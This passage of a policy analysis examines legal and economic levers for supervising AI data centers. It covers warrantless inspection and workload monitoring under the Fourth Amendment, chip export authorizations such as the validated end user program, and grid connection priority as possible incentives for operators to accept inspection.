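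The government's power to inspect without a warrant is less certain. Most of the rules that data centers face today, such as building codes and environmental permits, also apply to many other businesses, and under *Patel* such rules are poor evidence of close regulation. Data centers also lack anything like the liquor trade's history of warrantless inspection. Congress would first have to pass detailed rules on matters such as chip inventories and security. Courts might still resist warrantless inspections if the inspections themselves were the main evidence of close regulation. The Third Circuit has doubted that the government can lower an industry's expectation of privacy simply by requiring inspections.

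The government's best argument for inspections would be danger. Congress could record findings that a stolen model or a secret training run might cause great harm, and courts gave such findings considerable weight in the cases on guns and mines. But the Tenth Circuit observes that the Eighth Circuit seems to require danger, while the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh treat it as one factor.

*Johnson* also suggests that judges would ask whether inspecting data centers would reduce the danger. An operator could argue that its customers already have strong reasons to check its security, much as dog owners watch over their dogs. That argument is fair when the concern is protecting the customers' own models, but it does not apply when the customer is the danger or when the operator trains models for itself.

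Operators would also dispute how the industry is defined. A company that hosts shops' websites could argue it has little in common with one that trains the most advanced models, just as the charter boats successfully distinguished themselves from commercial fishing. Congress could reduce this problem by covering only very large clusters of AI chips.

The government would still have to show that surprise visits without a warrant were necessary. Nobody can hide tens of thousands of installed chips in the time it takes to get a warrant. Someone could stop a training run or delete a log within minutes, but an inspector can get a warrant beforehand and still arrive unannounced. The small number of operators also makes warrants more practical. Four visits a year to each of 200 sites, for example, would require at most 800 warrants, and far fewer if most operators let inspectors in. Congress would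 gain little by dispensing with warrants and would take on considerable legal risk.

Even if data centers qualified as closely regulated, a statute authorizing inspections would have to limit what inspectors could do. The Mine Act sets the number of visits and directs inspectors to published standards. Bank examiners have no comparable limits, and a law that gave compute inspectors the same freedom might fail the last part of the *Burger* test. Unless operators agree to wider access, Congress would therefore take less legal risk by copying mine inspection than by copying bank supervision.

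Inspectors probably could not force their way in without a warrant. In *Colonnade*, federal agents broke the lock on the caterer's storeroom, and the Court ruled that the statute allowed the government to fine the caterer for refusing entry but not to break in. In *Dewey*, the government asked a court to order the quarry to admit inspectors, which gave the operator a chance to raise any special privacy concerns.

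### A live feed of workload data

A supervisor might instead want continuous data on which chips are busy, how heavily they are used and how much traffic passes between them. This data could reveal a large training run while it is still under way, but a statute alone is less likely to be enough for continuous monitoring than for quarterly reports or visits.

The government's best argument comes from *Thompson*. An automatic feed from every large operator would leave officials no discretion over whom to watch, and under the First Circuit's reasoning the government would not have to show that less data would be insufficient. But *Thompson* helps only if data centers are closely regulated, which their operators are unlikely to concede. The Manhattan Institute, which urged the Supreme Court to take Thompson's case, argues that *Burger* allows inspections that are limited in time, place and scope,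 and that constant tracking has no such limits. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could copy Maine's approach in the many industries that courts already treat as closely regulated.

If data centers are not closely regulated, operators must have a meaningful chance to object. In *Wheely*, the Second Circuit could decide whether being able to sue before the first deadline gives them that chance when the demand is ongoing. If the court rules for the city because it does, a live feed would be easier to defend in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A ruling that upholds the rules only because hired cars are closely regulated would help compute regulators much less.

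Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by borrowing from the Bank Secrecy Act. It could require operators to keep detailed logs and to report only workloads above a set size, as banks report large cash transactions. Officials who wanted the logs behind a report would subpoena them, and the operator could object. This would be slower than a live feed, and officials might not learn of a disguised training run until it was over. They could reduce the delay by requiring operators to report within a day or so of a workload reaching that size.

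### Customers' data

An operator that consents to inspection cannot always waive its customers' rights. Lu distinguishes between records of how customers use computing power and the content they store or process. Courts have generally held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial, so customers probably could not object if an operator reported how many chips they rented, for how long and who paid.

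The Ninth Circuit's *Sanchez v. LADOT* (2022) supports the same conclusion. Los Angeles had required scooter companies to disclose the real-time location of every scooter, and a rider sued. The court ruled for the city because riders voluntarily gave their locations to the companies. But the Supreme Court had protected phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), because people can hardly avoid creating them and they reveal a great deal. Most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies that chose to do so, so they are more like the scooter rider than the phone user.

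The content of a workload, such as a developer's code or training data, has stronger protection. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer "confidential computing", which hides data even from the operator while the chips process it. Lu argues that a customer who uses these tools can reasonably expect privacy, as someone who locks a briefcase can. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the government from reading a message it lawfully holds. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. But customers' data may be protected even without encryption, since the Sixth Circuit has protected ordinary emails on a provider's servers.

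The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so an operator may examine its customers' data for its own reasons and tell officials what it finds. If a law forces the operator to search, though, courts may treat it as the government's agent. In a case about Google, the Sixth Circuit treated the company's scanning for images of child sexual abuse as private because federal law required Google to report any such images it knew about but did not require it to scan for them.

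Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule would have been lawful in this respect because it covered only training runs that operators knew about. A duty to search customers' files for dangerous projects would be much riskier legally, since the large operators do not appear to do this already and would struggle to argue that they were searching on their own initiative. This matters for disguised training runs, which an operator will not know about unless it looks for them. Congress could probably require operators to look for patterns that suggest such runs in chip use and network traffic, which they already monitor to keep their systems running. But if the measurements became detailed enough to reveal what a customer was computing, a court might treat them as content.

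Operators could ask customers to consent to inspection through their terms of service. Courts disagree about whether such terms defeat a claim to privacy, and those that think they do usually want clear notice. The terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not say that the companies will monitor content for the police. The companies could add a clause saying so, but customers who care about secrecy might then move their work elsewhere.

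Lu also argues that forcing operators to write software to decrypt customers' data would be unconstitutional compelled speech, because the software would contradict the operators' public promises of privacy. This is the least certain part of the article. Courts protect code that expresses ideas more readily than code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool looks more like the second kind. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the Federal Bureau of Investigation wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the bureau unlocked the phone by other means before the courts settled the question.

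Lu recommends limiting compulsory reports to objective measures of computing power, while conceding that regulators who receive less information will find it less useful.

### Inspection powers in Europe

European governments generally establish inspection powers by statute, without offering companies a privilege in return. The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law, requires member states to let their authorities inspect large cloud and data center providers on site, including through random checks. It does not cover data centers that a company runs only for its own use. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 allow inspections of cloud services. European human rights law protects business premises too, but judges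 mainly ask whether an inspection has a clear legal basis, is proportionate and comes with safeguards against abuse. In a 2015 case involving the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the EU's highest court held that the Commission does not always need a judge's approval before a competition inspection, because the company can obtain a full review afterward.

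## Could chip export authorizations be the benefit?

Congress could order some inspections, but anything as open-ended as a bank examination would probably need the operators' consent, and the government would have to offer them something in return. In 2024 the government offered data centers in many foreign countries easier access to advanced AI chips if they let American officials check their records and visit their sites. That offer may have lapsed in November 2026, but it is the closest the government has come to a charter bargain for compute.

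### Why the chips need a license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, because it feared China would use the chips to strengthen its armed forces and intelligence services. A year later BIS extended the requirement to many other countries, including the Gulf states and much of Central Asia.

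Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), explains that a sale can break US law even if the goods never enter the United States. An operator in Abu Dhabi therefore needs American permission to receive chips shipped directly from Taipei.

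### The Data Center VEU program

Commerce already had a program for "validated end users" (VEUs), which are foreign facilities that can receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. Until October 2024, it covered only China and India. Commerce then opened a version for data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) states that approved operators would get easier and more predictable access to chips "in return for their commitment to fulfill U.S. national security requirements."

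Either the operator or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply. The operator's own government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. The information requested under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), covered all four things a supervisor of compute would deal with.

| Subject | In the application | After approval |
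|---|---|---|
| Chips | A list of the goods the operator wants | An inventory twice a year, with dates of receipt |
| Security | Plans for guarding the site, protecting the network and vetting staff | Compliance with the security terms of the approval |
| Customers | Current and likely customers, and any ties to blacklisted organizations | A customer list twice a year |
| Workloads | How much computing power each use needs | A description of how each customer uses it |

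A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, led by Commerce, judged applications. It considered the operator's record, its ties to other companies, and its ability to prevent the theft of chips and the misuse of computing power. It also considered how well the host country controlled its own exports. Officials could visit the site before deciding, and an approved operator had to admit them later if they asked to review its records.

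If the committee agreed, Commerce sent the operator a letter that named the permitted goods and set conditions. Commerce could tailor the conditions to the site, for example by barring anyone working for a blacklisted organization or capping the computing power that Chinese customers could rent. This discretion resembles a bank supervisor's, but the inspections were narrower than a bank examination. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* limits the required reviews to records about the chips, their uses and the data center's customers. An inspector had no general right to read the operator's board papers or question its business strategy.

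An approved operator could receive the listed chips without waiting for individual licenses, but it needed further permission to pass them on to another company. An operator that Commerce turned down could still seek ordinary licenses. The program therefore offered faster and more certain access to chips that an operator might also have obtained without it.

Faster licensing can be worth a lot. A data center that has room for 10,000 chips and can rent out each one for $3 an hour would lose about $65 million in revenue if a license arrived 90 days late. An operator whose licenses usually arrive on time would gain much less, and might not think the program worth the extra scrutiny.

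The rule let Commerce revise, suspend or revoke an approval without first finding a violation. Commerce used the same power in the older program in 2025, when it announced that it would end the VEU status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China. It did not accuse either company of breaking the rules, and it later allowed the factories to receive equipment under one-year licenses.

It is unclear whether any data center won VEU approval. Commerce promised to list each approved site by name and location in its regulations, so an approval would have been public. But Morgan Lewis's guide for companies that build data centers abroad does not mention the program as a way to get chips, and the best-known approvals for large foreign data centers have been ordinary licenses. Without a well-documented VEU approval, there is no way to tell whether applying for one would have been faster than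 applying for an ordinary license.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, Commerce issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Close allies were largely exempt, countries under an arms embargo remained barred, and all others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule would have made VEU status much more valuable, because many more data centers would have needed permission to buy chips.

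According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule divided that status into two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become "universal" VEUs and build in most of the world under one authorization. Other companies could become "national" VEUs and build only in specified places.

The conditions also became far more detailed. Under BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, operators had to meet security standards comparable to the federal government's strictest for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and sites needed either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Twice a year, companies had to account for their advanced chips, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. They also needed permission to train the most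 powerful models outside the allied countries.

Universal VEUs faced limits on where they could put their computing power. For example, an American company with the equivalent of one million identical chips could keep at most 500,000 of them outside the United States. It could keep at most 250,000 outside the allied countries, and no more than 70,000 in any one of the remaining countries.

Under the rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), most buyers could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a license. Commerce calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is plenty for a university but far too few to train a frontier model.

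The program never operated on these terms. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the risk-data company Kharon, Commerce complained that the rule insulted dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Chip companies and allied governments had also protested.

But Commerce did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. It sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In late August the printed regulations still contained the VEU guidelines, including the language on windowless server rooms. Morgan Lewis warned companies that a later administration could start enforcing the rule again.

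The confusion extended even to who needed a license. On May 31, 2026, Commerce confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a gap. A data center takes years to plan and build, so an operator could hardly make costly commitments to inspection in return for a benefit with such unclear rules.

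### Licenses for the Gulf and China

The Trump administration handled large sales one at a time instead of approving trusted sites in advance. In November 2025 it authorized G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It promised that the licenses would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It is unclear from that phrase whether American inspectors can enter the data centers, how often the companies must report, or what would cause them to lose the chips.

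Morgan Lewis finds that the administration has imposed many of the diffusion rule's security and customer checks through individual deals like these. Case-by-case licensing lets officials bargain again before each large shipment. But other operators cannot see what they would have to do to get the same treatment, and Congress cannot easily judge whether the government got enough in return.

Commerce took a similar approach to China in January 2026. It had generally refused licenses for advanced AI chips, but it agreed to consider applications case by case for chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they ship. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, partly so that foreign militaries and blacklisted companies cannot use the chips remotely.

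These conditions depend on the laboratories and the buyers, not on American examiners inside Chinese data centers. Each buyer checks its own customers' identities, including that of any customer it might want to hide. In February, officials, companies and members of Congress were still arguing over whether the conditions were too weak or so strict that they prevented sales.

When President Trump announced in December 2025 that H200 sales could go ahead, he said the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. An administration that can exchange export permits for money may not insist on access to data centers for inspection.

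### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from renting computing power abroad that they could not import. Commerce had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally bring to China.

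A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. This gives operators a strong reason to find out who their customers are and which companies own them, but the rule does not by itself require operators to admit inspectors.

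The same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempted chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States. The exporter must report these shipments, and Gayed (2026) says in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the reports are monthly. An American operator qualifies because of where its headquarters are and doesn't have to agree to any visits. The exemption is valuable and covers five growing markets, but Commerce asked for little more than reports in return.

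The VEU program's status is less clear. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule removed "most of" the diffusion rule. Gayed, who writes a newsletter for investors, says in one place that the rule removed the Data Center VEU framework and in another that it removed only the program's caps. The caps and the universal and national categories came from the diffusion rule, so they are most likely gone. The original program predates the diffusion rule by three months, so Commerce could have repealed the diffusion rule and kept the original program. An operator that wanted VEU status in December 2026 would first have to find out whether it could still apply.

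### How much leverage a permit gives

A chip export authorization has some of the features that make bank privileges effective. Only the federal government can grant it, and officials can suspend it without shutting down the data center. Operators would also need to stay approved to get each new generation of chips.

Chips that have already arrived are harder to control, so an operator could install a large shipment and then become less cooperative. Morgan Lewis points out that US law does apply to some chips after delivery, since it forbids anyone to use, finance or service chips when they know an export violation has occurred. An operator that broke its conditions might therefore struggle to find a lender or a repair company. But if Commerce withdrew an approval because its policy had changed, as with the Korean factories, the chips already delivered would still be legal.

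The November rule is a good example of Commerce using future chip exports as leverage. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", though Commerce is not trying to take back the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster considers some of Commerce's claims about the earlier deployments open to challenge.

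A permit also loses value if operators can buy good chips elsewhere. Gayed argues that the diffusion rule pushed allied governments toward suppliers outside the United States. Gayed favors deregulation, but the concern is reasonable, and the VEU guidelines were evidently written with it in mind. They required approved operators to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips, which would have made it harder to leave the program later. This requirement works only while American chips are clearly better or easier to get.

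Officials could also misuse the leverage. If they can revoke an approval for any reason, an operator may fear losing it in a trade dispute unrelated to security. The yearly licenses for the Korean factories suggest a partial answer. A fixed-term approval gives officials a regular chance to reconsider, while the operator knows what it can receive until then.

### Data centers in the United States

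The most obvious weakness of the benefit is that it does not apply to data centers in the United States. A company that builds one in Texas needs no export license, so it has nothing to gain from VEU status and could train the world's most advanced models there without applying for it. A program built only on export permits would therefore require inspections of a site in Abu Dhabi but not of a larger one in Abilene.

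One reply is that Commerce can attach conditions to the company rather than the site. The diffusion rule would have done this with the largest American cloud companies, which build all over the world. To check that an American company kept at least half its computing power at home, Commerce would have needed to know how much it had there, so the guidelines asked for total figures that included parents and subsidiaries. Commerce could have gone further and offered universal status only to companies that admitted inspectors to their American data centers.

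Such a condition would work best on companies with big plans abroad. A company that builds only in the United States could ignore it, much as many state banks stayed out of the Federal Reserve System. Even a global company would weigh the value of its foreign sites against the burden of opening its domestic ones to supervision, and might decide to build less abroad. The new exemption further weakens the offer, because American companies can now build in Singapore or Brazil without VEU status. They still need licenses for the Gulf, where the administration has preferred to negotiate.

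Courts may also limit how far a condition can depart from the permit's purpose. Checking whether Chinese customers are renting chips in Malaysia is closely related to export control, much more so than checking how an American customer tests its models in Virginia.

### A barrier that the government built

An operator might also object that a chip permit, unlike deposit insurance, only restores a freedom that the government took away. Before October 2022, a data center in Riyadh could buy the best AI chips without a U.S. license. The government then required a license, and later offered relief from that requirement in exchange for inspection.

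An export authorization lifts a ban the government itself imposed, but so does a bank charter. A stronger justification is that inspection can remove the reason for the ban. The Commerce Department restricts chips because someone might smuggle them to China or rent them to its army. If inspectors can count the chips and see who uses them, that danger is smaller, and it makes sense to let the operator have more. The government would then be requiring inspection to reduce a danger, as it does with building permits, rather than withholding chips to extract concessions.

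This answer covers only inspections related to the original danger. The VEU guidelines also barred using the chips for censorship and limited where companies could train their own models. Each additional demand may be reasonable in itself, but it makes the license requirement look more like a bargaining tool.

A deeper problem is that the benefit lasts only as long as the export restriction. Under the 2024 rule, the conditions on an operator's chips end if the chips no longer need a license for that location, although officials can still review records of earlier shipments. The government would therefore have to keep restricting exports to keep inspecting. A broad restriction makes VEU status valuable to more operators, but it also gives more companies and foreign governments a reason to fight it, as they did in 2025. Commerce would struggle to maintain a restriction broad enough to draw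 in most large operators.

### What a domestic version would require

Congress would have to create a domestic chip benefit that operators want, because the export control statute does not let Commerce license ordinary sales between American companies. The statute covers goods that leave the country and their later movements abroad.

The most direct method would be to require a federal license to own more than a certain amount of computing power. Congress would have to choose the amount carefully, because the November threshold of about 760 H200 chips would cover many ordinary businesses. A cluster of 50,000 H200s has about 800 million TPP, 66 times as much, and a domestic threshold could reasonably fall between the two. Sellers would have to report their customers and track resales, since an unlicensed operator could otherwise buy secondhand chips or split its purchases among subsidiaries.

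A license of this kind would cover every large operator, but it would hardly be a benefit. Companies can buy the chips freely today, so they would see the license as a new restriction with an exemption attached. If Congress had the votes to require the license, it could probably pass an inspection law instead, without presenting it as a bargain.

Priority for chip orders would be closer to a real benefit. Congress could require manufacturers to fill inspected operators' orders first when chips are scarce. Operators that declined inspection could still buy chips but would wait longer. The January 2026 rule already favors American buyers over Chinese ones, because exporters must certify that there are enough of the chips for customers in the United States. But every American buyer gets that advantage without having to give inspectors access. Priority would be worth little once supply caught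 up with demand, and it could entrench the largest companies if small operators could not afford inspection.

Congress could instead offer permission to serve foreign customers. The November rule concerns chips sent abroad, so it largely doesn't cover rentals from data centers in the United States. Congress could require a license for large rentals to customers in certain countries and exempt operators that admit inspectors. The inspections would clearly relate to the permission, since officials would check who the foreign customers were and how much computing power they used. But this would give no incentive to a company that uses its data centers only to train its own models, and some of the most powerful models come from such companies.

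## Could grid priority, siting or tax treatment be the benefit?

An export permit is of little use to a company building in Texas or Virginia, but every large data center needs electricity, and many wait years for it. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls power the biggest roadblock to getting AI infrastructure running. Compute operators would therefore highly value faster or more dependable power. But the federal government makes only some of the decisions about power, while it has more control over its own land and the federal tax code.

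### How a data center gets power

A compute operator starts by asking the local utility for a connection. It specifies the location, how much power it wants and when. It usually has to pay a deposit and show that it controls the land, because developers often file requests in several places and build in only one.

The utility's engineers then model whether the new demand would overload lines and transformers, especially if a piece of equipment failed on a very hot or cold day, and work out which upgrades would prevent that. In much of the country a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market, checks the results and considers whether the region has enough power plants. The utility and its customer then sign a contract that settles who pays for the upgrades.

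Much of the wait for a grid connection comes from building the substations and lines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, expected some of the largest new data centers to wait up to seven years.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and transmission between states. States regulate sales to final customers, including data centers.

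| Decision | Who usually makes it | Federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity rates and contract for the site | The utility and the state commission | Little |
| Terms of high-voltage transmission | The utility or regional grid operator | FERC approves them, except in most of Texas |
| Zoning and building permits | The county or city | Little, except on federal land |
| Federal income tax | Congress and the Internal Revenue Service | Complete |

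A federal official might be able to speed up a transmission study, but could not promise that the state would approve the power contract or that the county would allow the building. In most of Texas, FERC does not control even the transmission study, because the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), is largely separate from the grids in the rest of the country.

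### Faster power for customers who accept cuts

Some utilities and grid operators already sometimes let a data center connect before grid upgrades are finished, in exchange for cutting its power use in the few hours a year when demand is highest. They build the grid for those hours, so it has room to spare at most other times. To cut its use, the data center might switch to its own generators, postpone some computing or move the work to another site.

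In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states including Virginia, to write terms for large customers located beside power plants, according to the law firm BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Some of the new services separate "firm" power, which the customer can normally count on, from "non-firm" power, which the grid operator can cut. A 1,000-megawatt site with 300 megawatts of its own generation might buy 700 megawatts of firm service and take the rest only when the grid has room. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned in June that none of these services was final. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has also approved non-firm service for large customers of the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains.

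Texas relied on compulsion instead. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers new customers that want 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose their backup generators and any similar requests they have filed elsewhere in the state. Those connecting after 2025 must also be able to cut their use, or switch to backup power, when ERCOT is about to black out other customers. Texas could impose these terms without giving a new privilege in return because a company that wants power from the Texas grid has to accept them.

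Both approaches are encouraging for anyone who wants to attach conditions to a grid connection, because data center companies accept intrusive terms, even letting an outsider interrupt their business, when the alternative is a long wait. But these terms also solve the problem that causes the wait, since a site that can cut its use at peak times needs fewer new lines. Admitting AI inspectors would not reduce the number of lines a site needs.

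### The federal commission's proceeding

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a national rule on connecting large electricity customers to the grid. His proposal included faster studies for customers that agreed to have their power curtailed. Such a rule could have given the federal government much more control over the benefit. Nearly 200 companies, states and other parties commented, according to RMI, an energy research group.

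On June 18, 2026, FERC decided against a national rule. It declined to claim federal authority over the connection process, Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* reports, and instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their existing terms. The operators had to address flexible customers, the cost of upgrades and how they study requests. The law firm Willkie suggests in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that going region by region would limit lawsuits. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

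PJM had proposed to cut power first to large customers that did not bring matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC found that the rules for cutting off customers intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. Under PJM's proposal, a single one-year review would cover both large customers and new power plants, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

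The October decision suggests that grid priority would be difficult to offer as a reward for AI inspection. PJM wanted to treat customers differently for a reason directly related to electricity, and it still faced legal obstacles from state authority and the ban on undue discrimination. A rule that favored inspected data centers would be harder to defend under existing law.

Congress could change the law, however. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, has proposed giving FERC authority over large connections, including flexible ones, according to a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. FERC could then at least offer the same terms in most of the country.

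### A bargain over electricity bills

Operators have already made promises to the government about electricity, but they concern money. Under President Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, large technology companies agreed to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* describes the new utility rates for data centers as essentially binding versions of the pledge.

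The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have required state regulators only to consider whether large users should bear the added costs, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, had described it as stronger, telling a House committee that it would write the pledge into law (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*). The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 in September 2026 (Hale 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

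The bill then failed twice in the Senate. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sought quick passage that same week and was blocked, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 30 it got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed. Boudreaux (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* that only four Democrats supported it. CBS News reports in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* that Democrats argued the bill did not go far enough.

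Two months later, Congress passed a stronger measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3. It requires large data centers to pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) adds that utilities must get financial guarantees or other funding from an operator before they build anything for its site. The operator may still owe its share if it later stops buying power. FERC has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose the detailed rules.

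Before the law passed, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion under the law's transmission provisions, $35 billion more than they might under the old policy (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, gives the period for these payments as ten years.

In the same law, Congress sped up federal permits for the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that data centers depend on. The law, which passed with votes from both parties, comes close to exchanging faster power for new obligations. But the reported obligations on data centers mainly concern costs, and none lets an official examine chips, customers or workloads.

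BAAJA also leaves the government less to bargain with. Operators will already benefit from faster permitting, and Blum reports that the law makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits. Energy companies wanted that protection because they had seen presidents of both parties block projects. A supervisor who hoped to use a federal permit as leverage would want permits to be easier to revoke.

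### What a year of power is worth

A rough calculation can show whether earlier power would be worth the cost of supervision. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is about $13.3 billion a year for each gigawatt. A one-gigawatt site can power roughly 500,000 chips, and renting them out at $3 an hour would bring in nearly as much.

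The value of connecting a year earlier depends on what the operator has already bought. If the chips are already installed, an operator that waits a year for power loses $13.3 billion of revenue but saves perhaps $1.3 billion on electricity, staff and maintenance, so the delay costs up to $12 billion. It may recover some of that by running the chips for an extra year at the end of their life, when they are out of date and earn much less.

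Now suppose the operator knew about the delay and postponed its purchases. It still has its money, so its main loss is that it earns its profit later. If the project would have been worth $6 billion more than it cost, a one-year delay at a 10 percent discount rate reduces that to about $5.45 billion, a loss of roughly $545 million. Losing customers to a faster rival would add to the loss.

Supervision would cost far less than the larger figure. A team of 20 examiners, the most the Federal Reserve assigned to any of the largest bank groups in 2014, might cost $8 million a year at $400,000 each. The operator's staff, record-keeping and security measures could bring the total to $50 million.

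| Item | Value today |
|---|---|
| Power a year earlier, with chips already installed | Up to $12 billion |
| Power a year earlier, with purchases postponed | About $545 million |
| Supervision at $50 million a year for 15 years | About $380 million |

These figures are illustrative, apart from the revenue per gigawatt. They suggest that an operator with idle chips would accept supervision eagerly, while one that had planned around the delay would accept it only if supervision cost less than about $72 million a year. Operators would also worry about less predictable costs. Shutting the site for a day would cost about $36 million in revenue, so an examiner's power to stop a workload could matter more to operators than the examiners' salaries.

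Insuring one bank's deposits does not use up another bank's insurance, but connecting one data center sooner may delay another, because a region has only so many engineers, transformers and spare megawatts. Grid priority could therefore favor the largest companies, as priority for chips could.

### Leverage after the connection

An operator connects a site to the grid once but would be supervised for decades, so it would have less reason to cooperate after the power is on. If officials' only sanction were to disconnect the site, they would rarely use it, just as the early Comptrollers of the Currency rarely used their power to close banks.

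This objection is strong but incomplete, because companies expand. An operator may start with 200 megawatts and ask for another 200 every year or two, and large companies always have requests pending somewhere. If an operator's record at existing sites affected its place in line for new ones, it would have a continuing reason to cooperate, much as banks want their supervisors' goodwill before they try to buy a competitor. That incentive would fade if the operator stopped growing.

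Priority during shortages would last longer. Grid operators and utilities have to decide whose power to cut when supply runs low, and they could cut uninspected data centers before inspected ones. A one-gigawatt site earns about $1.5 million an hour, so avoiding 50 hours of cuts a year would be worth up to $76 million, more than the assumed cost of supervision. Priority would be worth less to a site with good backup generators, and almost nothing in a region that rarely runs short.

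Officials would have to limit this priority to competition among data centers, because voters would not forgive a government that kept a chip cluster running while houses went cold. The priority could also only be partial, because engineers need to be able to cut off whichever customer will relieve the strain on a particular line, whatever its inspection record.

Operators may also avoid the grid. More of them are building their own gas plants, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed lighter federal regulation for data centers that supply their own power. A company with its own power plant would have little use for grid priority, just as a state bank in the 1880s had little use for a national charter.

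### Adding AI safety to the grid's rules

Electricity regulators already watch large customers, but for reasons other than AI supervision. In October 2026 the Energy Department urged PJM to be able to "continuously track" whether large projects open on time, shrink or fall through, but it did not ask what the data centers would compute. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department wanted this information to help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers.

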